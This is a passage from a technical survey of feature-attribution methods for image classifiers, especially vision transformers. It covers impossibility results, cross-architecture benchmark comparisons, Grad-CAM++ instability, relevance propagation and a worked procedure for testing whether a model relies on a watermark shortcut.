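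The result is a worst case and doesn't show how often trained vision transformers behave like $g$. It also doesn't imply that every attribution is wrong, since 1 is the correct total change in both models. The mistake is using that total to answer a question about small changes. The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, but those methods may still be unreliable.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, with 305 theorems checked by computer in the proof language Lean. They show that no ranking of collinear features (features that vary in exact proportion) can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of the ranking and does not refer to a sum. The order of two collinear features is effectively arbitrary, so they propose averaging Shapley values over an ensemble. Neighbouring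 patches in a photograph are often similar but seldom exactly collinear, so the theorem seldom strictly applies to them, but it does warn of a similar problem. If two patches carry nearly the same information, a test that uses only the order may reward or penalise a map for an arbitrary choice between them.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves two direct approaches open. The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, and in the example it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. For larger changes, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier needs snow to recognise a wolf can test it on photographs of wolves on grass.

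## How results change with the architecture, and what each method gives up

A method that finds the right patches on one network can miss them on another. Nishankar and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by running 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images each time. They timed every method and scored the maps with five measures, two for faithfulness and one each for localisation, stability and sparseness.

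ResNet-50 represents convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 represents the original vision transformer. The other six networks change how attention works. Swin-B restricts it to local windows, PVT-v2 shortens the list of keys and values, MaxViT-S alternates between local and global attention, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. The two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product that takes less compute.

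### Rankings that partly carry over

The table gives some of the scores in the pointing game, where random points reached 0.61:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
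| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Networks rank the attribution methods differently, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause much of the disagreement. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't transfer reliably to transformers. However, the order of the other nine methods carries over moderately well, with an average correlation, calculated from the published scores, of about 0.60, and about 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

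It isn't clear why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The researchers confirmed that the network still ends in a 7 by 7 feature map, and found that its values varied less across positions than Swin's (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 compared with 0.56, over 20 images). They attribute the failure to linear attention, which gives every position information from the whole image. But attention in ViT-B/16 is also global, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there, so global attention alone can't explain the failure.

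All the maps score lower on the energy test, which uses the object's exact outline. No method scored above 0.60, and Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored 0.27, not far above the random level of 0.18. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, though not on ViT-B/16. The test covered only six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, so the ceiling of 0.60 may not hold for occlusion, RISE or LIME.

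### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight by averaging its gradients. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum that favours some positions. Its original formula contains second and third derivatives, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, showed that the usual software computes something simpler:

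$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad \alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + S_k\, g^k_{ij}}$$

Here $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score at one position of feature map $k$, and $S_k$ is the sum of the values in that map. When $S_k g^k_{ij}$ is small, $\alpha$ is close to one half everywhere, and Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. This was nearly always the case on VGG16. In one image, most values of $\alpha$ lay between 0.48 and 0.53.

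$\alpha$ becomes unstable when $S_k g^k_{ij}$ is close to −2. If the values in a map of 196 patches average −0.5, then $S_k = -98$. Raising the gradient from 0.02 to 0.0205 then changes the denominator from 0.04 to −0.009, and $\alpha$ from 25 to about −111. A tiny change in the image can therefore reverse the sign of a feature map's weight and make it several times larger in magnitude.

Lerma and Lucas also found values of $\alpha$ beyond −1.3 million on VGG16, but they do little harm there. VGG16's feature maps normally come from a ReLU, so $S_k$ can't be negative. The denominator therefore approaches zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ sets those gradients to zero. A ViT's tokens contain negative numbers, so $S_k$ can be negative and the denominator can also approach zero where the gradient is positive.

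Nishankar and colleagues also trace the failure to the denominator, but they argue that global attention adds up many third-order terms of different signs, while local attention adds up only a few. The simplified formula doesn't support this, because $S_k$ sums over every position whatever kind of attention the network uses. A better explanation is that Swin-B ends by averaging each of its last feature maps and applying a linear classifier, so $S_k g^k_{ij}$ equals that feature map's contribution to the logit. About a thousand feature maps contribute to each logit, so each contribution is usually far from −2. In ViT-B/16, the class token can attend mainly to a few patches, which concentrates the gradient there while $S_k$ still covers all 196.

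The measurements are consistent with either explanation. On 100 images, the researchers recorded the largest relative change in each map under slight changes to the input. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 and a maximum of 523, while Grad-CAM had a median of 0.24. On Swin-B, both methods had a median of 0.18. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the software, averaging 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in this rerun.

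### Does a slower method give a more faithful map?

Average running times in the benchmark range from about 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad to 11 seconds for occlusion. Nishankar and colleagues sum up the comparison as "cost buys no fidelity", but the chart behind this claim plots running time against the pointing game, which measures localisation.

The faithfulness estimate tests the claim more directly. It hides successive groups of 448 pixels and correlates each group's attribution with the change in the model's output. On ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, two slow methods score highest, RISE (0.089) and occlusion (0.079), and the next best method scores 0.025. SmoothGrad, which has the best average rank in the pointing game, scores −0.034. Across all eight networks, however, the plain gradient has the highest average at about 0.14, ahead of RISE at 0.11, and it takes 32 milliseconds.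 All these correlations are small, and the differences between methods narrowly miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

The other faithfulness measure, faithfulness correlation, doesn't distinguish between the methods (p = 0.57), and all its averages lie between −0.072 and 0.085. This is probably because each run hides only 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and each correlation is calculated from only 20 runs. Twenty pairs of unrelated numbers would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread found between images. Šula hid 20 whole patches at a time and obtained correlations of 0.31 to 0.48 for GenAtt, so the measure can work when larger areas are hidden.

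The benchmark has several limitations. It scores the absolute value of every map, so a patch that lowers the class score counts as evidence for the class. This penalises methods whose signs carry information, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The benchmark uses only one random seed, and its networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size and architecture vary together. Small differences in running time also mean little, since SmoothGrad appears to be faster than a single plain gradient even though it repeats that gradient on several noisy copies of the input.

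This benchmark and its sequel, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), report identical pointing scores for 11 of the 13 methods on the networks they share, but they describe different setups. The benchmark describes 1,000 images and one colour normalisation for all networks. *HiLRP* describes 100 images and a separate normalisation for each network, and warns that the wrong normalisation can ruin a model's accuracy. At least one description is very likely wrong. If the scores came from 100 images, Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 would have a standard error of 0.05 and wouldn't differ clearly from the random level of 0.61.

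### Relevance propagation on newer transformers

The benchmark applied AttnLRP, like attention rollout, to ViT-B/16 alone, because AttnLRP had no published rules for the other networks' kinds of attention.

The sequel ran AttnLRP on five of these networks anyway. On Swin-B the relevance added up to 3.08 times the logit, and on PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and both EfficientViTs it added up to zero. The maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the pointing game, so a localisation test would not have revealed that the relevance didn't add up to the logit.

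HiLRP, the method proposed in the same paper, builds its rules from four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two inputs, normalisations or gates, and steps that only rearrange numbers. To cover a new network, a programmer labels each module with one of the four. The pixel scores add up to between 13% and 77% of the logit, so the paper's term for the results, "conservation-valid", is too strong. The paper leaves MobileViT-v2 out of these results because that network normalises over the whole image at once.

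A comparison with Shapley values gives better evidence about the rankings. Over 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with sampled Shapley values for image segments was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.06, so the two methods differ clearly only on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's low correlation there confirms that its failure on that model extends beyond localisation.

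### Faithfulness and stability in segmentation models

Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 in the August benchmark, but its maps were nearly flat.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It compares gradient maps with an intervention map, made by covering the cells of a 14 by 14 grid one at a time and recording how much the target score falls. This score is the average probability of a class inside the object's outline. All three networks were convolutional, so the results may not hold for transformers.

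To test the maps, they covered the highest-ranked 20% of the object's pixels and measured the share of the score that was lost. They measured stability as the correlation between maps before and after changes such as noise, blur and mirroring:

| Dataset | Map | Score lost (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBD | Gradient times activation | 0.223 | 0.978 |
| SBD | Intervention | 0.453 | 0.827 |
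| Pascal VOC | Gradient times activation | 0.287 | 0.978 |
| Pascal VOC | Intervention | 0.522 | 0.821 |

Their own method, dual-evidence attribution, combines the gradient map $A_g$ and the intervention map $A_r$:

$$A = 0.65\,A_g \odot (1 + 0.35\,A_r) + 0.35\,A_r$$

The intervention map beat the gradient map on deletion in all 17 runs, which is unsurprising because the intervention map's calculation is nearly the same as the deletion test's. It fell between the other two maps on stability. The experiments therefore show a conflict between stability and finding necessary evidence. The intervention map was the best at finding necessary evidence but the worst at finding sufficient evidence, with the lowest insertion score on both datasets.

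Sakib and colleagues also penalise a map if covering its highest-ranked pixels outside the object changes the score. Like a localisation test, this counts against a map that correctly highlights evidence in the background.

### The trade-offs by family

The table combines these results with evidence from earlier sections. The times come from different computers and settings, so only large differences matter.

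| Family | Architectures | Outputs explained | Readability | Strongest evidence of faithfulness | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | Any differentiable network | Any differentiable score | Grainy pixels | Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on FunnyBirds, close to the best method's 0.87 | 21–40 ms; Integrated Gradients 0.48 s |
| Corrected gradients | Needs a rule for each gate, product and normalisation | Any differentiable score | Patches, or smooth pixels with DAVE | Repair raised FullGrad+ from 40.6 to 64.2 in deletion across seven transformers | One backward pass; DAVE 1.1 s |
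| Grad-CAM | Needs a grid of features; fails on EfficientViT | Any differentiable score | A few smooth blobs | Correlation of 0.52 with Shapley values on Swin-T | 27 ms |
| Relevance propagation | Needs a rule for every operation | Any differentiable score | Fine pixels | AttnLRP scored 6.19 in removal tests on ViT-B-16; random 0.01 | 57 ms |
| Attention maps | Need attention weights; rollout also needs a class token | Any class with GenAtt; no particular class with rollout | Patch-sized blobs | GenAtt scored 0.456 on SaCo; random about 0 | Rollout 41 ms |
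| Activation patching (CAAP) | Transformers with patch tokens | Class scores | Blurred squares | Insertion minus deletion of 30.75 on ViT-L; next best 22.79 | One large extra pass |
| Perturbation | Any model; dropping tokens needs a transformer | Any score, even without gradients | Diffuse with RISE, whole regions with LIME | Records the model's actual response to a known change | RISE 0.67 s, LIME 1.5 s, occlusion 11 s |
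| Shapley values | Any model; learned explainers need training for each one | Any score | One number per patch or region | ViT Shapley led in deletion on three datasets, measured on a surrogate | 10 ms after 19 hours of training; up to 2 hours by sampling |
| Segments (XRAI) | Any differentiable network | Any differentiable score | A few whole regions | Insertion of 0.749 on ResNet-50; 0.575 for Integrated Gradients | Pixel map plus segmentation |
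| Optimised masks (SEAMS) | Any differentiable network | Class scores or token vectors | A few small spots | Insertion of 64.9 on ViT-B/16; 57.7 for DAVE | About 40 s |

Readable attribution maps are usually clear because they score large image regions, which can hide small cues. Fast methods avoid running the model on altered images, but they rely on a rule for dividing credit among parts of the image. Perturbation results depend on what replaces the removed regions.

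### A worked choice: does the model use a watermark?

Suppose a team has a ViT-B/16 that recognises horses, and many of the training photographs have a photographer's watermark in one corner, covering three patches. The team wants to know whether the model relies on the watermark.

The team should start by running repaired FullGrad+ on a few hundred horse photographs, because it is fast, gives one score per patch and did well in deletion tests. XRAI could average out the watermark's score within a large segment, and CAAP would blur it into its neighbours. For each image, the team compares the watermark's average attribution with that of other regions, such as the head and the grass.

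Hinns and Martens (2025) applied this kind of average to convolutional networks in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. For a task of telling zebras from horses, they put watermarks in random corners of the zebra photographs. The watermark's average attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. Grouping by name matters here because a pixel-by-pixel average would spread the watermark over all four corners. Some cues, such as signs of a patient's sex in an X-ray, are ones people can't see. For these, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) proposes correlations across a whole dataset instead.

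A high score is reason to suspect that the model relies on the watermark, but a low score doesn't rule this out, because repaired gradients assign no attribution to a patch whose only effect is to redirect attention.

Next, the team removes the watermark's three tokens before the first layer and records the change in the "horse" logit. As a control, it removes three tokens from another corner. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* describes a related search for cases where nobody knows the cue in advance. The search drops each of the 196 tokens in turn and divides the largest effect outside the object's rectangle by the largest effect inside it. A ratio above 1 flags the image. This search would miss a watermark printed across the horse, and it could miss one that is still recognizable with one patch missing. Dropping all three tokens together avoids the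 second problem.

The decisive test compares pairs of photographs that differ only in the watermark. The team adds the mark to clean photographs of horses, cows and empty fields that the model hasn't seen. It also removes the mark from marked photographs, ideally by restoring the corner from the photographer's originals. As a control, it repeats the test with a different mark of the same size and contrast. The team should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and compare logits rather than predicted classes, since adding or removing a cue the model relies on may not change the predicted class.

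| Removing the mark lowers the logit more than the control | Adding the mark raises it more than the control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the watermark |
| No | Yes | The model uses it, but other evidence can replace it |
| Yes | No | The mark may work only with other cues; check the edits for damage |
| No | No | No sign of reliance on these photographs |

The first two results count as confirmation if they hold across most of the new photographs. Agreement between several attribution maps does not, because the maps may all miss the same thing. High accuracy on clean photographs doesn't rule out reliance on a shortcut either, because Hinns and Martens found shortcuts that had little effect on accuracy.

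**Trace the cue if it needs fixing.** The same pairs allow the team to find out where the watermark's influence spreads. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replace the tokens at the cue's position with those from the clean photograph, one layer at a time, and calculate how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

$$W_\ell = \frac{z(x) - z_\ell}{z(x) - z(x_{\text{clean}})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the logit for the marked photograph, $z(x_{\text{clean}})$ the logit for the clean one, and $z_\ell$ the logit after the replacement at layer $\ell$. If the watermark adds 2 to the logit and a replacement removes 1.8 of that, $W_\ell$ is 0.9. Wang and Lu found that $W_\ell$ stays high in early layers, even as the cue's information spreads to other positions, but drops sharply in later ones. If the team tested only a late layer, it could wrongly conclude that the watermark has no effect.
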